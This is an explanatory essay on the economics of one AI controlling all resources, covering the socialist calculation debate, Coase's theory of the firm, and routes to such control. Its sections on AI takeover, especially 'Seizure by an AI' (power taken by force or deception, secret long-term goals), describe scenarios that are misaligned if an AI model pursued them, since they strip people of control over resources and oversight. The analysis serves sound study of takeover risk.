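# Control of the whole economy by a single AI: what would be lost with the market

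## What would it mean for one AI to control the whole economy?

Control of the whole economy by a single AI is a hypothetical outcome in which one AI system decides how all land, materials, machines, energy and labour are used. AI safety researchers worry about what aims such a system would have and whether people would survive them. Economists have an older worry, which they first raised against socialism. If one body owns everything, nobody trades, and without trade there are no market prices. Firms and households now rely on those prices to learn what is scarce and what is worth making. If the economists are right, even a well-meaning AI could run the economy badly.

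A single controller is one AI system, or many copies acting on one set of aims, that decides how all resources are used. No AI system holds this position today. A million copies in a million factories would still be one controller if they served the same aims, which a million human managers never quite do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that software creates a strong pull towards centralised decisions because it can be copied perfectly at no cost and run on all available hardware, whereas a human mind is confined to one brain.

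### Owners, prices and plans

In the economic argument, a resource is anything useful and limited, such as a tonne of copper, an hour of a welder's time or a site beside a river, so one use of it rules out another. The economist Armen Alchian, in Econlib's entry on property rights, defines ownership as the exclusive authority to determine how a resource is used. A private owner also has the right to whatever the resource yields and the right to sell or rent it on terms that both sides accept.

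*Economic Property Rights*, a book chapter from Cambridge University Press, distinguishes legal rights, which a state assigns, from economic rights, which are a person's actual ability to make choices about a thing. A thief who can drive a stolen car has economic rights over it but no legal right to it. By this distinction, an AI could hold economic rights over everything on earth even if humans still had legal title to all of it.

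Exchange is a transfer between owners, either of whom could have refused. A market price is the terms on which separate owners actually exchange a good. Prices let an owner see opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. A woman who leaves her warehouse empty gives up the rent somebody would have paid, and she knows how much that is from the offers she turns down. Alchian finds it paradoxical that the cost of her private decision depends on how everybody else values the warehouse. Exchange, market prices and this knowledge of opportunity cost all require plurality, meaning many owners who decide independently and can refuse one another's offers.

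The alternative is central planning, in which one body allocates resources by instruction. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that all economic activity involves planning of some kind, and that the dispute is over whether one authority plans for the whole system or many people plan separately. A central plan also needs an objective function, the quantity that the planner tries to maximise, which might be tonnes of steel, total income or years of healthy life. Whoever writes the objective function decides in advance what will count as a good result. AI researchers use the same idea under other names; Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists reward functions and loss functions among the equivalents.

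### Bostrom's singleton

The best-known concept of a world under one authority is the "singleton", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with one decision-making body at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and borders. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop.

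A singleton need not run the economy. It may contain many different independent agents with their own aims, and a machine singleton might only guarantee security, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. Shops, firms and prices would then carry on. A single controller has much more control, since it has also taken over every decision about resources. Bostrom warns against picturing a singleton as a large human bureaucracy, because a machine might have none of the familiar rigidity, lack of imagination or micromanagement. A good singleton could also end arms races and other contests that independent powers cannot stop among themselves.

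According to the same essay, a wrong turn in economic policy under a bad singleton could last indefinitely, which makes the economic worry much more serious. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system today, rivals may overtake it, some of its people leave, foreign technology seeps in, and richer neighbours give reformers a model. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures.

### Three economies under one controller

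A single controller might leave people more or less to decide, or nothing.

In a consumer-led economy, the AI owns every mine and factory, while people receive an income and spend it as they like. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, describes mathematically how purchases can steer an economy in which no human works in production or management. The objective function is the sum of *p* times *x* over all goods, where *x* is the amount of a good that reaches consumers and *p* is the price at which they buy exactly that amount. Purchases serve as votes on what to produce. Prices shift as quantities change, so somebody has to keep measuring them. McAllester concedes that the rich cast more votes than the poor, and thinks prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

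Goods that consumers don't buy directly, such as an engine that goes straight into a car, have no consumer price, so the AI has to calculate a value for them as part of its plan. This value is a shadow price, the gain in the plan's objective from one more unit of a scarce resource, computed without any trade. A consumer-led economy therefore keeps only part of the price system, because people can still refuse to buy a car they dislike but no one can refuse to supply the AI with an engine.

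In a custodial economy the AI decides consumption as well as production, on people's behalf. A serious argument for something like this is that markets follow ability to pay, and respond more to wants, which advertising shapes, than to needs. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that with artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks, societies could instead allocate resources by genuine need through universal public services. That proposal leaves societies in charge. Growiec and Prettner go further in the best of their scenarios, where a benevolent AI whose goals are perfectly aligned with human flourishing maximises people's long-run utility across a fully automated economy. Its goals would have to be right before it took over, because people could not step in afterwards to correct a mistake.

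In an indifferent economy, the objective function does not include people. Naudé repeats Bostrom's thought experiment of a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It would harm people without malice, because it would use the energy and materials they need. The Slate Star Codex blog essay *Ascended Economy?* describes a similar outcome reached through ordinary business decisions. In its example, a battery company exists because its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders want a comfortable retirement and a mother wants a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each replacement raises profits and removes a human purpose from the business.

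*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) observes that in the present economy humans mostly produce for other humans, with human wants driving most demand and human abilities driving most supply. Under full automation, supply would no longer depend on human abilities. Human wants would still drive demand in a consumer-led economy, but not in an indifferent one.

### Large AI companies and governments with AI tools

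A handful of giant AI companies would not amount to a single controller. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines market concentration as the degree to which a small number of companies control an industry, which reduces competition and gives those companies more control over prices. Such companies still buy electricity from suppliers, hire people who may leave, and sell to customers who may do without. This trade still takes place at prices, even if a monopolist's prices may be bad ones. Hayek put monopoly halfway between competition and central planning, and said that few of the people who talk about this arrangement like it when they see it.

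A government that uses AI to sort tax returns or hospital queues is further still from this kind of control, because it buys its supplies from owners who can refuse to sell. Even a state that planned its entire economy by AI could consult other countries' prices and trade with them.

Concentrating control of the economy in one AI would create an extreme case of a single point of failure. The *International AI Safety Report* uses this term for a part whose breakdown disrupts the whole system, and gives as an example one AI system with a central role in the economy.

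### The argument, step by step

The economic case against a single controller runs as follows.

1. One AI system decides the use of all resources.
2. There are therefore no separate owners.
3. Without separate owners there is no exchange.
4. Without exchange there are no market prices.
5. Without market prices, the information that they carry about scarcity and alternative uses is lost.
6. Without that information, the controller allocates resources worse and finds fewer new products and methods.
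7. People are therefore worse off than they would be with the same technology and many owners.

Market prices would disappear under a single owner almost by definition, provided that "owner" means whoever really has control, because one owner cannot trade with itself. Alchian describes a milder form of the same condition under socialism, where people who see a better use for a resource cannot buy it because the rights are not for sale at any price. The consumer-led economy is a partial exception, since consumer goods keep their prices and only machines, materials and other producer goods lose them. Losing those prices alone may still be a serious loss. The modern debate began with Ludwig von Mises's claim, known as the calculation problem. As *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) summarises it, common ownership of the means of production removes the prices a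 planner needs to compare one production plan with another.

The dispute starts with whether the controller could get the information that prices carry in some other way. If it could, prices could disappear without much harm. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that even a superintelligence could not, because much of the relevant knowledge comes into existence only when entrepreneurs take risks and compete. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think Hayek's case against central planning should be reappraised, because AI can codify local know-how and process far more of it.

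The conclusion about welfare compares a single controller with a market. Growiec and Prettner suggest that full automation could raise growth towards 20 to 30 per cent a year. At 25 per cent, an economy that wasted a fifth of its output would be back where it started after one year. People under an inefficient controller could therefore be far richer than anyone is now and still be worse off than they would be under a market. Lost innovation, however, would lower the growth rate itself, so the gap with a market economy would widen every year. Anyone arguing on economic grounds alone that the result would be catastrophic, and not just worse, would have to rely on lost innovation and on Bostrom's point that nobody would be left to overtake the controller.

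### Copper for two factories

Suppose 100 tonnes of copper are for sale this month and two factories want them. (The figures are invented.) A motor factory wants 80 tonnes and could pay up to $14,000 a tonne before its motors stopped being worth making. A pipe factory wants 60 tonnes. It needs 20 of those for valves, which have to be copper, and would pay up to $13,000 a tonne for them. It could use plastic in place of the other 40, so it would pay at most $9,000 a tonne for those.

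Together they want 140 tonnes. The seller raises the price, and once it passes $9,000 the pipe works switches to plastic for its ordinary pipe and orders only 20 tonnes, which brings total orders down to 100. The seller has never heard of the plastic, and the motor works may not know that the pipe works exists. Hayek made the same point with tin, whose users need to know only that they should economise on it, not why.

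If one controller owned the copper and both factories, nobody would bid. The factories would request 80 and 60 tonnes, and a controller that knew nothing more might cut both requests in proportion, to about 57 and 43. About 23 tonnes would then go into pipe that could have been made of plastic, instead of into motors. By the market's figures, this would waste about $114,000.

A controller that knew about the plastic would do better. It would send 80 tonnes to the motor works and 20 to the pipe works, as the market did. It would also find that one more tonne of copper would add $9,000 to the plan's value, which is copper's shadow price. Hayek accepted that such numbers are useful even without trade. He wrote that even a single mind with all the data would need a numerical value for each scarce resource, or it would have to rework the entire plan at every small change.

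In the market, the $14,000 and the $9,000 depend on what customers pay for motors and what plastic costs, which are also prices. Without market prices, the controller would have to work out both figures together with the values of everything else.

### Inefficiency and misdirected efficiency

A controller that wastes copper is inefficient: it aims at what people want but achieves less of it than it could. The other danger is that the controller runs the economy efficiently for ends that are not ours. A paperclip maximiser, for example, might have excellent shadow prices. It would value each tonne of copper by the paperclips it helped to make, waste none of it, and send none to the valves or the motors unless they also helped to make paperclips.

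If anything can reduce the inefficiency of central planning, better computers and richer data should. But they would also make a controller with the wrong aims more dangerous. People living under one would have reason to hope that Mises and Hayek were right that a planner cannot allocate resources efficiently without market prices.

Markets do not reliably prevent misdirection either. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that lower transaction costs do not guarantee valuable ends, and a market without friction can still cater to manipulated preferences or amplify unequal starting positions. But a central authority can go wrong on a larger scale. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) cites the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain out of the region as possible, so the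 famine did not result from a failure to compute the right allocation.

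## How could one AI come to control all resources?

Companies already run parts of the economy by instruction, but none has come near running all of it. The standard explanation begins with *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), by the British economist Ronald Coase. He noticed that economists described prices as directing every resource, even though a factory workman changes departments because his boss tells him to. Coase asked why, if a boss can do the job of prices, one big firm doesn't produce everything.

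### Why firms stop growing

Using the market is costly because a buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm saves much of this expense by making one contract with each employee, who agrees to follow directions within certain limits, so the details can wait until the employer knows what he needs. But managing is costly too. As a firm grows, each extra transaction tends to be harder to organise, and the people at the top make more mistakes about where to use the firm's resources. Coase expected both problems to worsen as the firm's work covered more places and more kinds of task. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

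Suppose, again with invented figures, that any transaction costs $100 on the market. A firm can organise its first transaction for about $20, but each further one costs it 8 cents more than the last. The firm stops growing at 1,000 transactions, where the next would also cost $100. If AI managers cut the increase to 0.8 cents, the firm would grow to 10,000 transactions. If they cut it to zero, the firm would never have a reason to stop growing.

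AI could also make markets cheaper to use. If software that compares offers and writes contracts brought the market cost down to $25, the firm with the 0.8-cent increase would stop growing at 625 transactions, fewer than it handled before anybody used AI. Coase saw the same possibility in the telephone, which would shrink firms if it cut the cost of using prices by more than the cost of organising. So anyone who predicts giant firms needs a reason to think that AI will help managers more than it helps traders.

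The best candidate is agency cost, the loss that arises when the people who carry out decisions have different aims from the people who make them. For example, a department head might pad his budget or a plant manager might hide bad news, so the company pays auditors to check on them. Traders in a market also have conflicting aims, but a trader who gets a bad deal can go elsewhere, while head office has to work through its own staff.

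### Copies that share values

Copies of one AI might not have conflicting aims. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) imagined a company whose workers are all artificial general intelligences (AGIs) that try to do what the chief executive wants. It would avoid almost every cost that comes from differing values, including monitoring, costly displays of loyalty and deals that fail because one side knows more than the other. Large companies already benefit from spreading fixed costs over more output, and without those costs of differing values, little would offset that advantage. Dai wrote that if output were all that mattered, he didn't see why it wouldn't be best for copies of one AGI to control everything.

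Much of this depends on honesty. In the copper example, the pipe factory asked for 60 tonnes but could have made do with 20. A human manager might keep quiet about the plastic for fear of a smaller allocation next year, but a copy of the controller would have no reason to hide it. Dai's example is a monopolist who would like to charge each customer slightly less than the most that customer would pay. Customers won't reveal that figure truthfully, so the monopolist sets one price for everybody and loses some sales that would have benefited both sides. Copies with the same values could avoid this loss by asking each other for the figure.

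The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his newsletter, found the argument compelling but thought that it left out a problem. When he had worked in large companies, his difficulty was that the company's plan, if it had one, was too big and complicated for him to understand, not that he disagreed with its aims. Perfectly loyal copies would still have to pass on what they knew, and that might take a lot of resources.

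Dai answered with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. Each division could run like a separate company, with a chief executive who intervenes only in the rare cases where coordination would bring a gain. Shah worried that without outside competitors, the company would lose the information that comes from seeing which firms succeed, though he guessed that the effect was small. Dai replied that separate accounts would still show which divisions were losing money. By the end, Shah was more convinced that agency costs are the larger problem. Dai admitted some doubt, because Hanson had written that coordination can be poor even when values match perfectly.

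Dai implicitly concedes that central planning adds little. If it is most efficient to leave the divisions alone most of the time, the gain comes almost entirely from common ownership and common aims.

Bostrom had made a similar point in his book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that bureaucratic inefficiency and agency problems limit the growth of human organisations, but that the modules of an AI system need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole.

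*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how an operator might keep copies of an emulation loyal. Emulations are software models of human brains that could replace people in almost any job. The operator would test an emulation's motives exhaustively, save it, run copies of it on short tasks and delete each copy before experience changed its values. Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of emulations that accept this treatment for the sake of shared aims. The operator could also save an emulation at its most alert and start every task with a fresh copy in that state, which might multiply its productivity several times. Because emulations are cheap to copy, competition would push their wages down to the cost of the computers they run on. Even a modest advantage in productivity would then let a superorganism outbid independent emulations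 for those computers, so Shulman expected superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson disagreed, pointing out that evolution and human organisations both achieve strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones, which suggests that loyalty becomes harder to achieve with scale. Copies that do different jobs would adapt to those jobs, and their values might diverge as a result. Constantly replacing them with one saved version would prevent this, but there may be no easy way to merge what they had all learned into that version. Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade would easily achieve most of the same gains, and that Shulman had shown at most that organisations would become somewhat larger.

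Dai thinks AGIs escape part of this objection. Emulations that are good at different jobs come from different people with different values, whereas each copy of an AGI could specialise and "probably still maintain value alignment" with the whole. But nobody has shown that an AI can spend years running a port or a hospital without acquiring aims that its copies elsewhere don't share.

### How well AI agents work together now

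Existing systems allow a rough test. Engineers often give several copies of a language model different roles, such as programmer and reviewer, and have them work on a task together. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 records of such teams in seven software frameworks and identified 14 ways they fail. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the number of records in the same project at just over 200. It attributes about 42 per cent of failures to poor specification of tasks and roles, 37 per cent to misalignment between agents and 21 per cent to inadequate checking of results. "Misalignment" here includes breakdowns in communication and agents losing track of what the others have done, as well as conflicting objectives.

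These agents coordinated badly even though they had no careers to protect. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list of failures to its own agents. They withheld relevant information at a rate of 0.8 per cent, but failed to ask for clarification at a rate of 6.8 per cent, drifted away from the task at 7.4 per cent and disobeyed explicit instructions at 11.8 per cent. Dai appears to be right that copies seldom hide things from each other, and Shah appears to be right that other coordination problems remain. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that fail because they are unreliable from agents that fail because they pursue goals of their own. Shared values would prevent only the second kind of failure.

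Cemri's team doubted that better models would fix the remaining problems. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* quotes, they argued that even sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically in a badly structured organisation. But *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes a study of five frameworks in which clearer roles and better orchestration left many of the problems unsolved.

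*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which a single agent with the same tools often matched or beat a team at a much lower cost. This shows that dividing work among copies is expensive, but it hardly helps the case for many owners, since the remedy could be one bigger agent. The same paper describes debates between agents in which pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. A company that makes this mistake loses business to a rival that doesn't, but a single controller would have no rival.

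All this is weak evidence about AGI. Models have improved greatly since the 2025 studies, and the results depend on the frameworks chosen. Even *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, published in October 2026, examines only multi-round conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often agents communicate successfully. But the existing evidence does count against the assumption that copies of one model will coordinate well just because they are copies.

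### Many specialised services

Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubts that the world needs a single general agent. He expects what he calls comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each perform a limited task, including developing new services. Engineers already build complicated products from specialised components. A self-driving car with a voice interface, for example, has separate parts for vision, planning and speech. Drexler sees no compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system to hold conversations, steer vehicles and do research. With separate services, people can also have one system compete with another or check its work.

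Shah noted that services built for different tasks would probably have agency problems with one another. Dai saw this as a reason to expect competition to push the world from services towards one AGI. Shah agreed but said the main argument for services is that they are easier to build.

Drexler's account of how machines learn gives one reason control could become concentrated. A manufacturer of self-driving cars pools the experience of its whole fleet, so a fleet a hundred times larger gathers experience a hundred times faster, at a hundredth of the training cost per car. This favours whoever has the most machines in use, even if each piece of software is narrow. A thousand specialised services with one owner and one set of aims would still amount to a single controller.

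### Growth of one company

A company that wanted to own everything would have to buy it from people who can refuse to sell, and competition authorities could block the purchases. Dai suggested that competition law might not prevent mergers between monopolies in different industries, since they never competed with each other. Shah thought courts would follow the spirit of the law and block such mergers anyway, though neither of them claimed any legal expertise.

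In Coase's theory, the market provides another check. A manager who organises production at a higher cost than the market can go back to buying on the market, so a company that grows voluntarily has to justify each step. The check weakens as the company grows, because fewer independent suppliers are left to buy from, and it disappears when the last one is gone. The final acquisitions, which would create the single controller, would therefore have the least evidence to justify them.

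In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how governments could remove the legal obstacles themselves. He is exploring a tail risk, an outcome that may be unlikely but would be catastrophic. In his scenario, politicians who are anxious about foreign rivals and desperate for growth create separate rules to speed up AI development. These rules give AI companies an edge in acquisitions, and an "AI black hole" absorbs energy, logistics and much of the rest of the economy. Because AI also matters for weapons and intelligence, the companies become partners of the state and then part of its security apparatus. They could punish a country or a disfavoured firm by cutting off software it cannot do without.

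Carvalho gives reasons why AI might produce this result when previous technologies did not. AI automates thinking, the work people moved into when machines took over manual tasks. It is useful in nearly every industry, and a company can supply it to the whole world from one place, so a few firms could control much of the world's cognitive labour. He admits that the result depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leading models.

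Two of Carvalho's other fears don't depend on this. Elites who no longer need workers or soldiers would have less reason to pay for public education or a basic income. People who cannot compete with AI might also stop acquiring skills, and output could then fall instead of growing rapidly. He compares the result to what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

His scenario ends with a handful of giants, mainly in the United States and China, and so stops short of a single controller.

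### Takeover by a state

A state could take the remaining steps by decree. Dai wrote that if the argument of *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* is right, it seems quite plausible that some countries will nationalise all their productive resources as soon as feasible and place them under one AGI, perhaps one that answers to a supreme leader or a small group. This would let them outcompete countries unwilling to do the same. Shah also thought this route was more dangerous than corporate growth, particularly where citizens had lost effective control of their government.

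Shah and Dai disagreed about whether competition would force other countries to follow. Shah asked what countries are competing for, since an inefficient country does not go bankrupt and disappear. Its voters may replace the government, but then governments are competing to please voters, which Shah found much less alarming. Dai answered that countries compete for power and prestige, and that those that fell far behind would have little influence on the future. He recalled that many people in the West supported central planning while the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs. He added that this was also a warning against using theory to predict the future, as he was doing. Shulman had described even stronger pressure. If an economy of emulations doubled every few weeks, a country that banned superorganisms could become helpless against one that allowed them, and other countries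 might drop their bans to avoid the same fate.

This pressure exists only if a single controller is more productive. If Mises and Hayek are right, a country that put everything under one AI would fall behind its neighbours, and competition between states would protect against such control. The danger would then be that a country with an early lead, perhaps because it could direct everything into weapons, might conquer the others before its economic weaknesses showed, leaving no other states to compete with it.

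### Seizure by an AI

An AI that took power by force or deception would not have to outperform the market. Bostrom observed that the loyalty of an AI system's parts, which helps it grow, also helps it pursue secret long-term goals. It has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe, and human conspiracies often fail because of such people.

Shulman thought that a government could use the same advantage. Copies of one trusted emulation could staff an entire army, police force and bureaucracy, with perhaps one copy to watch each resident. They might enforce a liberal constitution or permanent totalitarian rule. Drexler doubts the usefulness of general agents, but he accepts that advanced AI services would make it easier for somebody to build a dangerous one. Seizure by an AI gives people less say over the controller's objective function than any other route to a single controller.

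### Gradual delegation

Control could also pass to AI gradually, without a merger, a decree or a coup. In *Ascended Economy?*, the owners of the battery company replace one person after another because each replacement raises profits. Drexler doubts that this process would run to completion, and argues that competitive pressures give people little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems. An owner can ask an AI for an excellent plan and still decide whether to follow it. It is harder to say whether owners would keep making that decision themselves if a rival could act sooner by leaving it to AI.

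Delegating decisions to AIs would put a single AI in control only if companies all used copies of the same system with the same aims, or if different systems joined forces. If a thousand companies each handed their decisions to a different AI, the economy would still have many independent decision-makers. *AGIs as collectives* argues that there will be strong incentives to copy a single AGI many times and to connect the copies so that they can share knowledge. Dai had suggested in an earlier post that different AGIs might coordinate by merging their utility functions into one. Shulman proposed a method that requires less trust, in which rival superorganisms enforce a treaty by sending joint teams of inspectors into each other's territory. Enough such treaties would create a singleton, though its members might still trade with each other.

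### How concentrated AI is now

The blog essay *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* describes the business of making and renting out AI models as dominated by OpenAI and Anthropic. When the essay appeared, Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up, while Google and several Chinese companies were still trying to catch the leaders. The essay suggests that cybersecurity could entrench the top two, because defenders need a model at least as good as the attackers' and so neither side can settle for a cheaper one. But it also cites the economist Jason Furman, who thinks that the leading edge of AI has become fiercely competitive instead of consolidating.

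The ranking of OpenAI and Anthropic is not settled either. Anthropic concentrated on selling to businesses, and according to the same essay, demand for AI agents that write software has probably lifted its revenue past OpenAI's, or soon will. The essayist had earlier wondered whether AI would become a low-margin business, like the airline business, and still thinks that followers could catch the leaders and drive down their profits if progress slows.

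A company could dominate the AI business and still be small compared with the whole economy. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so revenue of $1 trillion would equal less than 1 per cent of it. The company's true share would be even smaller, because revenue includes payments to suppliers, while output counts only the value added.

But revenue can also understate control. If a company's AI made the purchasing and investment decisions of every large firm, the company might earn only modest fees yet control nearly everything those firms owned.

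## What do market prices do that a single controller would have to replace?

An AI that took control of every resource would start with a full list of prices from the last day of trading, and could use them for a while. Mises accepted in *Human Action* (1949) that a new socialist government could do the same. But he asked what use the prices of 1900 would be to a director in 1949, and he thought the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany could keep accounts only because they could look up foreign prices. A controller of the whole world would have no foreign prices to look up, so it would need a replacement for its inherited prices once they were out of date.

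### A common unit for costs

Mises (1920) made the original argument in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He imagined a state that owned every mine, factory and railway. Its citizens could still trade consumer goods, even using money, so a beer drinker could trade away his allotment of soft drinks. The government might also know exactly what it wanted. It would need no arithmetic to prefer 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 800, or to decide whether it would rather have the wine or 500 hectolitres of oil. But it would have trouble choosing between different ways of producing these goods, because machines and materials would never change hands and so would have no prices.

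Mises gives the example of a new railway. The line would make some transport cheaper, but building it takes labour, iron, coal and machines, and nobody can subtract tonnes from hours. Suppose, with invented figures, that two routes would carry the same traffic. A tunnel takes 40,000 tonnes of steel and 3 million hours of work. A longer line around the mountain takes 60,000 tonnes and 2 million hours. The longer line saves a million hours but uses 20,000 more tonnes of steel, so it is the better choice only if a tonne of steel is worth less than 50 hours of work. If steel is $800 a tonne and labour is $30 an hour, a tonne is worth about 27 hours, and the engineers should choose the longer line. If labour is $10 an hour, a tonne is worth 80 hours, and they should choose the tunnel. The engineers could not find this ratio by studying steel and mountains, because it depends on everything else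 that people could do with steel and labour.

In a market, the ratio comes from the bids of everyone who wants either. Mises added that market prices act as a check on each producer. A manufacturer who cannot earn enough to cover the price of his steel learns that somebody else can make better use of it.

Many socialists of the time proposed labour hours as a substitute for money. Mises answered with an example of two products. The first takes eight hours of labour plus two units of a raw material, and the second takes nine hours plus one unit. Each unit takes an hour to extract, so both products count as ten hours of labour, although the first uses twice as much of the scarce material. A planner who counted everything in kilowatt-hours or computer time would make the same kind of mistake.

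Mises then came close to answering his own argument when he conceded that a planner might value a machine or a material by working out which needs would go unmet without it. That value is very nearly a shadow price. But he objected that the planner could not express all these losses in one unit, because people can rank the things they want but cannot measure how much they want them. He thought that only exchange turns their rankings into numbers.

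An objective function supplies the missing common unit, which in a consumer-led economy could even be money. The controller would calculate shadow prices in dollars for a tonne of steel and an hour of labour, and divide the first by the second. So Mises's strict claim that a common unit requires trade in capital goods looks wrong in principle, though it is much less clear that anyone could obtain the figures.

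### Setting prices by trial and error

In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), the Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange accepted that a planner needs prices for producer goods but argued that it could get them without private owners. He credited Mises with forcing socialists to face the problem. In Lange's scheme, people spend their incomes as they like, the state owns the firms, and the Central Planning Board sets a price for every machine and material. Managers must take these prices as given, choose the cheapest method of production, and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything that piles up.

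Cement is an example, again with invented figures. At a price of *p* dollars a tonne, builders want 1,000 − 5*p* thousand tonnes a month and the cement works offer 200 + 3*p* thousand. The board knows neither formula. It starts with a price of $60 and raises it by $1 for every 10,000 tonnes of shortage.

| Round | Price per tonne | Builders want (thousand tonnes) | Works offer (thousand tonnes) | Shortage (thousand tonnes) |
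|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | 700 | 380 | 320 |
| 2 | $92.00 | 540 | 476 | 64 |
| 3 | $98.40 | 508 | 495 | 13 |
| 4 | $99.68 | 502 | 499 | 3 |

The price is approaching $100, the price at which builders want to buy 500,000 tonnes and the works offer the same amount. If the board had reacted three times as strongly, raising or lowering the price by $3 for every 10,000 tonnes of shortage or surplus, the price would have risen from $60 to $156, fallen to about $22 and then risen to about $210, moving further from $100 each time.

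Nearly thirty years later, Lange acknowledged that he had simply assumed the process would settle down. (By then he thought a computer could do the same job in less than a second.) It is even harder for prices to settle when there are many goods, because a rise in the price of one, such as cement, can increase demand for another, such as timber. The American economist Herbert Scarf (1960) constructed an example with only three goods in which prices that follow this rule circle the right ones forever. Lange observed that prices in real markets can also fail to settle. In a cobweb cycle, for instance, farmers plant too much after a year of high prices and too little after a year of low ones. The possibility that prices never settle is therefore a poor reason to prefer either system.

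Mises also objected that trial and error works only if the searcher can recognise success. A man who has lost his wallet can search room by room because he will recognise it when he finds it. An entrepreneur recognises success by his profit, but a director without prices for machines and materials cannot calculate one. Lange's scheme seems to avoid this problem, since managers can calculate profits from the posted prices and anyone can see a shortage. Mises replied that the managers would only be playing at markets, as children play at war.

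Mises argued in 1920 that when a coal syndicate supplies an iron syndicate, no real price forms unless each owns its business. An owner who bids too much for coal loses his own money, whereas a state manager loses the state's. Hayek raised a similar objection, according to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. An army of controllers would have to check the managers' calculations, and it was unclear what would motivate the managers or stop them from cheating.

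A single controller might avoid most of this problem if its copies kept the same aims. It would still face another of Hayek's objections, from his 1940 review of Lange's scheme. Many ships, buildings and large machines are unique and built to order. A board cannot find the right price for a unique turbine by waiting to see whether a surplus builds up.

### Tin

Hayek's 1945 essay moved the argument from arithmetic to communication. He wrote that economic problems arise only because things change. If nothing changed, a planner could draw up one good plan and keep to it. In practice, managers make new arrangements every day, and one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver. The facts behind these decisions are spread among the people who make them.

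The tin shortage in Hayek's example could come from a new use for tin or from the loss of a source of supply. If a mine floods, smelters bid more for the remaining ore, so tin costs more, and a food canner switches some of its products to glass jars. The canner's orders raise the price of glass, and a brewer who had been using bottles changes to aluminium cans. The brewer has adjusted to the tin shortage without buying tin or knowing about the flood. Hayek argues that no member of the market has to survey the whole of it, because each one's field of vision overlaps with those of others.

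He claimed that people "move in the right direction" while knowing very little, not that these adjustments are perfect. Prices guide these adjustments less well when they are rigid, though firms can then change other terms in their contracts.

A planner could try to collect the same facts as statistics. But statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and these differences may matter for a particular decision. Hayek mentioned the shipper who makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. A monthly total of shipping capacity would be no use to him. (Whether an AI could gather such facts without statistics is a separate dispute.)

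### What unlimited computing power would solve

Writers often run the arguments of Mises and Hayek together. They differ most sharply over a controller that can calculate anything at once.

Hayek wrote that if one mind had all the relevant information about preferences and resources, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". A computer with unlimited processing power could solve that problem. His case against a single controller rests entirely on the claim that it would never receive the information.

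*Mises as Social Rationalist Pt V*, by the economist Joseph Salerno, collects passages from *Human Action* in which Mises imagines a director with all the technical knowledge of his age and a complete inventory of materials and workers. The director's experts answer every question correctly, and everybody agrees with him about what the economy is for. He still cannot decide how to build a house, because each method uses different amounts of timber, labour and time, and without prices he has no common unit for adding them up. Salerno concludes that rather dull entrepreneurs with patchy knowledge could keep a market economy going, while a planner with perfect information could not act rationally at all. He also thinks uncertainty about the future is as much a problem for markets as for plans, so Hayek's kind of comparison does little to decide between them.

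Salerno's argument implies that neither faster computers nor better data would help a single controller, which is hard to accept. A controller who knew every possible use of timber and labour, and how much each use mattered, could work out what would be lost if there were one log fewer. Hayek said nearly the same in a dispute with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who had written that consumers automatically value the means of production when they value consumer goods. Hayek replied that the values of the means of production also depend on the supply of each resource, so they would follow automatically only for a mind that knew all these facts at once, as the controller discussed here would.

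Other economists have divided along the same line. According to Gmeiner and Harper's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, Leland Yeager held that prices make calculation easier and that a planned economy would be possible if somebody could centralise the knowledge that prices carry. Salerno answered that people without private property cannot act freely, so a central allocation would differ from the market's. He may be right, but a different allocation is not necessarily worse. *The Hayek and Mises Controversy* (2004) says that Salerno and his allies Murray Rothbard and Jeffrey Herbener thought the problem Hayek described might not stop a socialist state from working.

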